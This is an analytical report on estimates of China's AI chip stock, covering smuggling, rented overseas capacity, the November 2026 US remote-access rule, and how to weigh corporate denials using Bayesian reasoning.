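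The Malaysian government is better placed to find out because it can compare individual export declarations with the companies behind them. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* on 19 November that the government plans to do this with its customs and enforcement agencies. If it publishes the results, analysts could check how many of the illegal shipments it finds were already on Epoch's list, and so replace at least one assumed detection rate with a measured one.

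## How much computing power does China have in total?

Chinese companies get computing power from smuggled chips, lawfully imported chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented in data centres abroad. Aqib Zakaria made the most complete public estimate of all four combined for ChinaTalk in spring 2026. He put the total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Period covered |
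|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2020 to the end of 2025 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | To about the end of 2025 (mid-2025 for some makers) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | To early 2026 |

Zakaria seems to have calculated the range for the total by adding the four low ends and the four high ends, as with the smuggling estimate. If the errors in the four parts are independent, the range should be more like 2.2 million to 4 million. But Zakaria claimed only to be right within an order of magnitude, so the wider range may be closer to what ChinaTalk believes.

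### Lawful imports and Chinese chips

Lawful imports are the most certain part of the total, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue and designed most of these chips specifically for China. Zakaria counts about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s. The H20s outnumber the H800s 13 to 1 but add only about twice as much computing power. The least certain import figure is for the about 200,000 A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

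The H200s that Washington approved in December 2025 came too late for this count. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China even as deliveries began in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there, about 2% of its reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. After halting shipments, it also left China out of its next forecast, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

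Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have reached the mainland. That fits reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each, and it adds only about 2% to the chips already in China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add a third. If that number is right and Beijing lets the chips in, China would gain more computing power than it had lawfully imported by the end of 2025.

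Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed chips by computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes second with 470,000 chips, but these are so much slower that they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria trusts these figures more than those for smuggled or rented chips because several makers publish accounts. It is less certain that the chips reach their specified speeds.

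Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies could have covered most or even all of its share of the 904,000 chips, so that total is a poor measure of what China's own factories can make.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. Counts of Chinese holdings exclude them because such counts assign each chip to its owner. If ByteDance rents a cluster from Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database credits the chips to Oracle. Chinese customs records don't include them either, since the chips never enter China. Comparisons of American and Chinese holdings therefore count the computing power that Chinese companies rent from American firms as American rather than Chinese.

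Zakaria estimated the rented share with a simulation that used a range for each known or rumoured project. The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor is the biggest variable. The simulation also includes Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and American, European and other Asian data centres mentioned in tender documents or press reports. Zakaria then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. Nobody has measured that multiplier, a weakness it shares with the detection rate in smuggling estimates.

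King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead looked for the lowest and highest possible figures. For the highest, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million. Removing what the leading American AI labs were using left 11 million, and further deductions brought the total that anyone could rent to about 9 million. The lowest figure, 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that reporters and companies have disclosed.

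King thinks the true number is probably near the low figure, and the 9 million is useful mainly as a measure of the uncertainty. Chinese companies could rent several times as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates without exhausting the supply. The 670,000 and ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 are not independent, since both depend on press reports about the same kind of project. ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered clusters may explain much of the difference between them.

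The cloud companies could quickly narrow the range by disclosing what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers for this figure, and none would answer. King writes that if providers track it, they don't publish it or, as far as King knows, give it to the US government.

Zakaria wrote that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using chips they rent abroad for large-scale training. A reader replied that the distance from China should not matter much for training, which is probably right. The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data with one another constantly, but they don't have to exchange much with the company's offices in China. Distance would matter if a lab tried to combine small clusters in several countries into one. The reader thought China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad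 were a bigger obstacle.

Moonshot's behaviour suggests that labs want rented chips both to train models and to serve users. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company mainly wanted capacity to serve users but also asked about training clusters. When Hess reported on the same search in early November 2026, American law did not stop cloud companies from selling that capacity to Chinese customers.

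### The November rule

That changed on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. According to BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rule also introduced the licences for chip exports to five countries that Washington considers likely routes for diversion.

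The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls covering only physical exports let China use American technology through the cloud. The department has now acted without waiting for the Senate.

Within days, the rule led Moonshot to drop the Indonesian deal that The Information reported. Assuming a Blackwell chip rents for $3 to $4 an hour, the deal's $150 million would have rented roughly 4,000 to 6,000 of them for a year. That is more than Unemployment Labs thinks Moonshot needed for the final training run of Kimi K3.

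Landlords are also becoming more careful. The data-centre company DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed that rented 18 megawatts of capacity, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 18 megawatts is enough for about 13,000 H100s or 9,000 B200s. This would be 1% or 2% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. The US government had also put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, so the November rule may not have been DayOne's main reason for ending the contracts.

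Nobody knows how much of the million or so H100e the rule will take away. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for how much computing it affects. ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips predates the rule and may already be too high. Washington can cut off rented chips, unlike those in Inner Mongolia, so this part of the total could shrink quickly. But data centres that have to identify their customers will collect the information that Zakaria and King had to guess at.

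### Working backwards from use

A day after Zakaria's article, Nick Corvino published a second estimate for ChinaTalk that starts from how Chinese companies use their chips. The two had not compared numbers while working, but Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated how much computing power it takes to serve users. The largest single item is business customers who connect their own software to a model, at about 50,000 H100e, based on disclosures by OpenAI and a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Another 45,000 is for surveillance, military and industrial uses, the item Corvino trusts least. About 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000. Everything adds up to 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Since companies keep spare capacity for busy hours, Corvino assumed that 55% of the chips set up to serve users are working at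 any moment:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, Corvino began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, added 50% on the assumption that Chinese labs understate their use, and estimated how many such runs and experiments all the labs conduct. This came to 298 million hours a year, or about a hundred times V3's reported total. A training chip that works for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours:

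298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino calls the fewest chips that could handle the work. The last step increases this fivefold. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

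The 20% figure comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

There is a bigger problem with this step, because it seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes serving chips that are waiting for requests and training chips that stand idle for eight months of the year. If 20% is the share of chips working at any moment, Corvino should have applied it only to the chips at work. These are the 237,000 that serve users and, averaging 298 million hours over the whole year, about 34,000 for training:

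(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

The corrected estimate of 1.4 million is half of ChinaTalk's figure. The correction makes the match between the two methods much weaker support for 2.8 million than it seems. It doesn't show that China has only 1.4 million, since the workloads are rough guesses and the 20% is even rougher. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the joint result as a range of 2.5 million to 2.8 million.

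### Five per cent, a third or almost half?

Other published figures look very different from ChinaTalk's. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while ChinaTalk says that China has access to more than an eighth. Most of this gap comes from what each group counts. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates and a world total of about 20 million H100e, adding one category in each row:

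| What the total includes | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese makers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch's 5% corresponds to the first row. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese makers.

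Epoch AI's smuggling report says that its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's total. This implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or slightly less if Epoch rounded the fraction down. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.82 million. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, because Epoch counts about 208,000 more smuggled H100e than ChinaTalk but appears to leave out the smaller Chinese makers, whose chips ChinaTalk puts at about 204,000 H100e.

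In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This does not mean that smuggling had grown from a third to a half. Grunewald's share includes rented chips, and so does the total. ChinaTalk's own figures give:

(452,000 + 1,026,000) ÷ 2.84 million ≈ 52%

Using King's figure of 670,000 for rented chips lowers the share to 45%, and adding Epoch's smuggling estimate brings it to 49%. The published estimates therefore give a share of "almost half". That figure is also later than the others. During 2026, Huawei made more Ascends and overseas data centres installed more Blackwells, and these changes push the share in opposite directions.

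The same problem affects growth percentages. King writes that rented chips could be increasing China's computing power by more than 60%, but this compares the rented total of 670,000 with lawful and Huawei chips only. Compared with all the chips ChinaTalk estimates are in China, the increase would be 37%.

The real disagreements are smaller. Epoch and ChinaTalk differ by about 210,000 H100e on smuggling, and ChinaTalk and King differ by about 360,000 on rented chips. Together, these differences equal about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total. The uncertainty within each estimate is much larger than the differences between the estimates.

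### Cards, petaflops and B300s

Differing units also make the estimates hard to compare. The market research firm IDC found that suppliers shipped about 4 million AI cards in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC counts every card equally, whatever its speed, so its figure for 2025 alone exceeds ChinaTalk's total for all years.

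By that measure Nvidia led the Chinese market with 2.2 million cards, and Huawei sold 812,000. Epoch AI finds that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by the end of the year, not counting smuggled chips. Both can be true, since an H20 has a fifth of a 910C's arithmetic speed. But most of IDC's 2.2 million can't be H20s, because Nvidia had already made more than a million of its 1.5 million H20s in 2024. They may be smaller cards that ChinaTalk and Epoch don't count. The Huawei figure is more useful, because it is close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis predicted.

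The Chinese government measures computing power in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An official speech from March 2026, found by a ChinaTalk reader, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 reaches about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so that total could equal either 1.6 million H100s or 800,000. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.82 million for chips in China, and IDC's Chinese statistics also use 16-bit numbers. If the government did the same, its total is a rare official check on the outside estimates, though it's unclear whether it includes smuggled chips.

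A single forecast can give different totals, depending on how the chips are used and which chip they are compared with. Grunewald predicted that the chips China would acquire in 2026 would equal about 320,000 B300s for training, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The same chips would equal about 670,000 B300s for serving users, because older and weaker chips are much further behind a B300 in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. The training figure would be about 740,000 H100e when converted by arithmetic speed.

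The forecast also shows why predicted computing power shouldn't be added to an estimate of what China already has. Grunewald expected lawfully imported H200s to provide about 60% of the total, which would have required roughly 440,000 chips. Grunewald later estimated that about 40,000 had arrived by November.

### What public databases miss

Another way to measure a country's computing power is to list its data centres. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a database of 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and searches in English and Chinese. To see how much they had missed, they compared the Chinese systems with IDC's estimates of all 16-bit computing power in China. Their database covered between 10% and 20% of IDC's estimated total in every year from 2020 to 2024.

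Dividing the performance of the known Chinese systems by that share would only return IDC's national total, because the share comes from that total. IDC's figure for the end of 2024 was 725,000 petaflops, less than half of what the Chinese government reported a year later.

The database's gaps were largest for the most important companies. Press reports and analysts estimated that ByteDance had about 310,000 Hopper chips at the end of 2024, but the database included 8,000. It included none of the 230,000 that Tencent reportedly bought that year, and almost none of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Its coverage of total performance was better because Chinese announcements often state a system's speed but not which chips it uses.

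Chinese owners of supercomputers have reasons to publish less about them than they used to. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new machines often led to American sanctions on the companies and research centres behind them. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. The export controls of October 2022 gave owners another reason to disclose less, especially if they used smuggled chips. Owners who do announce something may give one total for several sites, or a number of server racks that outsiders can't convert into a number of chips.

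Pilz and colleagues are cautious about how much this secrecy matters. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and their coverage of China did not fall. American companies also hide a great deal. The database contained about 5% of the H100s that Google reportedly bought in 2024 and less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. China has 15% of the computing power in the database, three times its share in Epoch's ownership figures, probably in part because those Google chips are missing.

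## Who denies what, and what does a denial tell us?

None of the companies that own, sold or made the disputed chips has published a count, although doing so could settle much of this argument. Most have replied to accusations, but few of their replies contradict the claim that the chips are in China, even though newspapers tend to call any such reply a denial.

Suppose a reporter accuses a lab of using 1,000 smuggled Blackwells. The lab could say that it has no Blackwells, or that it has broken no law, which might be true if it rents the chips in Thailand. It could also say that it knows of no smuggling, decline to comment, or ignore the reporter. Of these responses, only the claim to have no Blackwells contradicts the accusation outright.

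### Nvidia's changing answer

Jensen Huang made Nvidia's best-known denial in May 2025, when he told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China*, 2025). According to Fortune, he argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they want to keep buying.

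There was already evidence at the time, as *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China ten months earlier. Serrano (2026) also points out in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* that the argument based on weight leaves out smaller servers and individual chips.

Nvidia's position has narrowed since then:

| Date | Nvidia's or Huang's position | What it leaves open |
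|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "No evidence" of diversion | Diversion that Nvidia hasn't noticed |
| December 2025 | Smuggling through sham data centres is "far-fetched" | Other methods |
| October 2026 | Smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" | The number of chips |
| November 2026 | Nvidia "debunked" the claims about Megaspeed | Other buyers |
| 1 December 2026 | Megaspeed diverted nothing, "to the best of my knowledge" | Whatever Huang doesn't know |
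| 3 December 2026 | Smugglers do move Nvidia chips, but Nvidia has no proof against Megaspeed | How many chips, and who moved them |

The October phrase, from a Tom's Hardware headline, could be true or badly misleading depending on which total the smuggled chips are compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, but about a third of what Epoch thinks China has.

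Huang gave the first December answer in a prepared statement for two House committees, which *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes at length. He also denied illegality and knowing involvement, writing that Nvidia had complied with all applicable laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Later that day, under oath, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He would not say whether he stood by his earlier denials.

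At the Senate hearing two days later, Huang spoke more plainly about the smuggling but blamed "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. A month earlier, the company had called such claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

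Huang's denial "to the best of my knowledge" is weak evidence because he professed to know very little. He could not tell the House committees how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, handled export compliance. By the committee's count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

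Huang's defence also rests partly on ignorance. Nvidia says the Commerce Department never sent it an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino notes that Huang's defence is easier to make if the department suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never sent a letter. However, relying on ignorance as a defence gives a seller a reason not to check its customers closely.

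### What the others have said

China's government mostly attacks the rules. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about the H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was "not aware of the specific situation". She then objected to the United States "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to the Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Her answer neither admits nor denies that the university has the chips. The ministry was much firmer about the allegation that Alice Huang was a spy, which a spokesman called "groundless speculation" and a smear, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Some coverage has mixed the two up, although the ministry's denial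 of spying did not address chips.

The Chinese labs have said even less. DeepSeek describes the hardware for particular jobs but has never published a total, and it did not respond when Reuters asked about Blackwell chips. Moonshot disputed one set of loan documents, but that denial covers only one deal. Neither company appears to have said publicly that it has no banned chips.

Huawei advertises its future chips in detail but has published no count of the dies it got from TSMC. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That statement is best read as a denial that it supplied Huawei knowingly, because TSMC also told two governments that one of its chips might have reached a restricted company.

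US officials also differ in their public statements. The White House has accused Moonshot by name, while the Commerce Department has had to defend its own record. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) quotes the department as saying it handled the Megaspeed case "strictly by the book". The same page attributes most of the public account of that inquiry to unnamed officials.

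### Who gains from which number?

Nearly every party to the dispute could benefit from a high estimate in one setting and a low one in another. The motives below are inferences from each party's position.

| Party | Possible gain from a high figure | Possible gain from a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | It can argue that the controls fail, so it may as well sell openly | Less risk of prosecution and of compulsory chip tracking |
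| Chinese government | American controls look futile | Chinese chips get the credit, and Washington has less reason to tighten the rules |
| Chinese labs | Investors and recruits think them well supplied | Less trouble with both governments, and more credit for clever engineering |
| Huawei | Customers trust it to deliver | Fewer TSMC dies make its chips look more Chinese |
| TSMC | None that is obvious | A smaller penalty, since the maximum depends on the value of the sales |
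| US officials and lawmakers | A stronger case for new laws and larger budgets | Existing enforcement looks competent |
| Analysts | More attention, and support for stricter enforcement | Support for the view that the controls work |
| American AI labs | Hidden chips explain a rival's cheap success | Investors think Chinese rivals are far behind |

DeepSeek shows how a lab's incentives depend on its audience. According to SemiAnalysis, its job advertisements boasted of "10,000s" of GPUs, and in the leaked transcript its founder gave investors a figure for its Huawei chips. Huawei chips are safe to boast about because Beijing wants labs to buy them and Washington has no smuggling case to bring over them. If an investor asked about Blackwells, answering would mean describing a possible crime in front of witnesses.

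The American government's interests conflict too. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees, want Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year. A high smuggling estimate helps them but hurts the Commerce Department, which was supposed to stop the smuggling. Gioino reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. President Trump has acknowledged that he supported Huang's return to Nvidia partly because he was worried about a falling stock market.

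An official who makes an accusation without publishing evidence may still have some. *The New York Times* reported that American investigators discovered Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang while surveilling her in the smuggling inquiry, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). So investigators in at least one case collected intelligence that nobody published for a long time. Officials may withhold an intercepted message because publishing it can show the target how to avoid the next interception. An official with no evidence can give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists.

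A person's stake in a claim is not enough reason to dismiss it. In May 2025 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and needs Nvidia's chips itself, argued for tighter controls. It cited smuggling cases, including 70 graphics cards that Hong Kong customs had found in a shipment of live lobsters and a woman with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly. Nvidia accused American firms of telling "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

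Nvidia was partly right, because neither case involved large AI servers. But customs officers had photographs and documents, and Anthropic was right that people smuggled chips. Anthropic's commercial interest was a reason to check its claim, and the evidence supported it. Almost every source has a motive, so a motive alone isn't enough reason to ignore one.

SemiAnalysis gets publicity from startling numbers, but it also sells its data to people who lose money when the data is wrong. That gives it a motive to be accurate, which is one reason to take its DeepSeek estimate seriously even though outsiders can't see how it was made.

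### How much should a denial change your mind?

Imagine 200 labs, half of which have banned chips. Before any of them speaks, the chance that a given lab has them is 50%. Now suppose that all 100 labs without banned chips would deny having them, and that 95 of the 100 labs with them would do the same. A reporter who calls everyone hears 195 denials, and 95 of them are false:

95 ÷ 195 ≈ 49%

So a denial lowers the suspicion from 50% to about 49%. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The size of the change depends on how much more often innocent labs issue denials than guilty labs do, not on how firmly they deny it or how often denials are true in general.

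By the same arithmetic, a denial raises the probability of guilt only if guilty labs deny more often than innocent ones, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

Innocent labs sometimes stay silent too, so silence doesn't prove guilt. A Chinese lab that answers an American reporter may invite more questions, annoy its own government, or seem to accept that American law applies to it. If 70 of 100 guilty labs and 60 of 100 innocent ones ignored the reporter, a lab's silence would raise the probability that it was guilty only from 50% to 54%.

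Repeating a denial adds very little, because a lab that has decided to deny something will deny it every time. Ten denials, each with the same 95-to-100 ratio, would bring the suspicion down to about 37% only if they were independent. Denials by different companies may not be independent either. Megaspeed says inspections by the Commerce Department, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no violations. Nvidia says it investigated the claims about Megaspeed and debunked them. Both companies are partly relying on the same inspections, so an error in those inspections would weaken both denials.

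A denial is stronger evidence when lying would have serious consequences. Earlier in 2026 Huang declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify about chip sales to China and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. When he did testify, he gave up the claim he had made freely to reporters. If only 40 of the 100 guilty labs would lie under oath, and all the innocent ones would still deny, a sworn denial would reduce the probability of guilt from 50% to 29%. Chinese labs are unlikely to testify to Congress, but a specific statement about chips in a prospectus for a share sale might have a similar effect.

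A specific denial deserves more weight than a general one because it gives other people something to check. "We comply with all laws" is nearly impossible to disprove, but a bank transfer between Moonshot and the owner of the Qingyang servers would disprove Moonshot's statement that the two had no business relationship. Moonshot's statement may deserve only slightly more weight than a general denial, though, while nobody outside China can see the bank records.

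### What would carry more weight?

People rarely admit to things that could lose them money or send them to prison unless those things are true. Huang's concession is the most famous example here, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a flat denial would probably have hurt him more. By December 2026, prosecutors had charged several people and reporters had traced Blackwells to Shanghai. He also told the House he had seen reports of smuggling, which suggests he was partly repeating the news. His testimony makes it very hard for Nvidia to go back to saying there is "no evidence", but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many chips there are.

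TSMC's warning to the American and Taiwanese governments was a more credible admission, because it concerned TSMC's own records and exposed the company to a large fine. But TechInsights was taking the Huawei chip apart at about the same time, so TSMC may have expected the news to come out anyway.

Documents written for another purpose can be useful evidence. Serrano describes how *The New York Times* used corporate filings to trace nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia linked to Alice Huang and her relatives. Twenty-eight of the servers had Blackwells, and most of the others had H100s or H200s. If each server held eight chips, there were about 3,200, six times as many as C4ADS found in trade and procurement records. The newspaper could not establish when the servers entered China. Some of the H200s could have arrived lawfully in 2026,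 but many of the filings are older than the rule that allowed them.

Finding one good document can change our suspicion of a company far more than a long search that finds nothing. Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies with banned servers list them in a filing, and that 1 of every 100 companies without banned servers falsely lists some, perhaps to get a loan. If we initially thought a company was 50% likely to have banned servers, finding such a filing would raise that probability to 91%. Finding no filing would lower it only to 48%, because most companies with banned servers don't list them.

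Physical evidence depends least on anyone's honesty. Sophgo's denial of any link to Huawei did not cast doubt on the TSMC-made die that TechInsights found in an Ascend 910B. Similarly, the rack in Shanghai refuted Huang's argument that Blackwell systems were too heavy to smuggle.

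## What can chip estimates tell a government about a rival's AI?

A government that knew exactly how many AI chips China had would still have to work out what Chinese labs could do with them. Some of the chips are broken or still in boxes. The rest belong to many companies, which use them to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train new models. Two labs with the same number of chips can also produce models of very different ability.

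### From a national total to one training run

The table below starts from ChinaTalk's estimate of all the chips that Chinese companies own or rent and works down to the chips one lab uses for a final training run. The three percentage ranges are guesses, chosen to show how the uncertainty grows.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own or rent (H100e) | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |
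| Share installed and working | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those that one leading lab can use | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of the lab's chips in its final run | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chips in the final run (H100e) | 1,440 | 13,440 | 138,240 |

The highest result is 96 times the lowest, although no single row varies by more than a factor of four. But an analyst is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the final run is about 4,000 to 43,000 H100e. Unemployment Labs estimated run sizes of about 5,000 to 7,500 H100e for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which are near the bottom of that interval.

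If an informant gave the government the exact national total, the top of the interval would still be about eight times the bottom, down from ten times, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other three steps. An exact count of smuggled chips alone would help even less.

Those three steps are hard to observe from outside. A working chip may be poorly suited to the job. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models. The 910C makes up about a sixth of ChinaTalk's total. Pilz and colleagues warn that finding a cluster of chips doesn't reveal who uses it, because many owners rent out their machines through the cloud.

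Company accounts can help with the last step. Epoch AI compared what MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reported spending on computing with the estimated cost of their final training runs. It matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because a lab pays for most of the work months before a release. Outsiders have no such accounts for DeepSeek.

A model's quality depends on its training text, design and post-training as well as the size of its training run. Running at 35% utilisation for 75 days, 13,440 H100e (the middle figure) would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but the model wouldn't necessarily be nine times as good. If the lab's methods might be three times more or less efficient than the analyst assumes, the ten-fold uncertainty about the size of the run becomes a 25-fold uncertainty about its effective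 size.

### Why count chips at all?

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, need a lot of electricity, and are much harder to move in large numbers than a training method, which a researcher can take to a rival lab in her head. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium, which governments learned to track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It predicts that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. (Its co-author Alexandr Wang also told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s.) However, the paper recommends tracking chips mainly to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states, rather than to measure China's progress.

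More computing power generally improves AI performance, even after training. OpenAI found that its o1 model gave better answers when it had more time to think. So a lab can improve a model's performance with chips it didn't use to train the model.

The main argument against relying on chip counts is that labs keep finding ways to build capable models with fewer chips. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 four months later at a fraction of the price. A month after that, the Rhodium Group paper *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) questioned five assumptions behind American AI policy, including that chip controls would widen America's hardware lead and that American labs could stop foreign rivals from benefiting from their research.

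Goujon and colleagues called better methods a complement to computing power rather than a substitute for it, since a lab with more chips can adopt a published method and use it to build a bigger model. This is a good reason to keep comparing countries by their chips, but chip counts are less helpful for judging a single lab, which may have a method it hasn't published.

Distillation is a bigger problem for judging a rival's AI by its chips. If Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, as the White House alleges, some of the computing behind K3's abilities ran on chips Anthropic was using, and no count of Chinese chips would include it.

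### Three thousand chips among hundreds of thousands

The best estimates for the recent Chinese runs go up to 3,000 Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e each:

3,000 × 2.5 = 7,500 H100e

Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled stock is 660,000 H100e, and the low end of its interval is 290,000:

7,500 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 1.1%

7,500 ÷ 290,000 ≈ 2.6%

So even the low end would be enough for dozens of training runs of this size. In theory, Kimi K3 could also have been trained without smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies lawfully bought 116,000 H800s, enough for 15 such runs at once, although most of those chips are needed for other work and their slow connections make them harder to use together. A government that wants to know whether China can train a model like K3 therefore learns almost nothing from the dispute over smuggling totals.

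The totals become more useful for larger runs. A secret Chinese run on a cluster the size of xAI's Colossus in mid-2025, about 275,000 H100e, would use 95% of the smuggled chips in Epoch's low estimate but 17% in its high estimate of 1.6 million. If the low estimate is right, the run would have to rely heavily on Huawei's chips and lawful imports. In either case, the lab would need to bring the chips together and find almost 400 megawatts of power, which would be much harder to hide than the chips.

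### What a larger total makes possible

A country with 1.6 million H100e could carry out 213 runs of K3's size at the same time, compared with 38 for a country with 290,000. The extra capacity would be useful for experiments, including ones that fail, because labs try many ideas before they find one worth a full run. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

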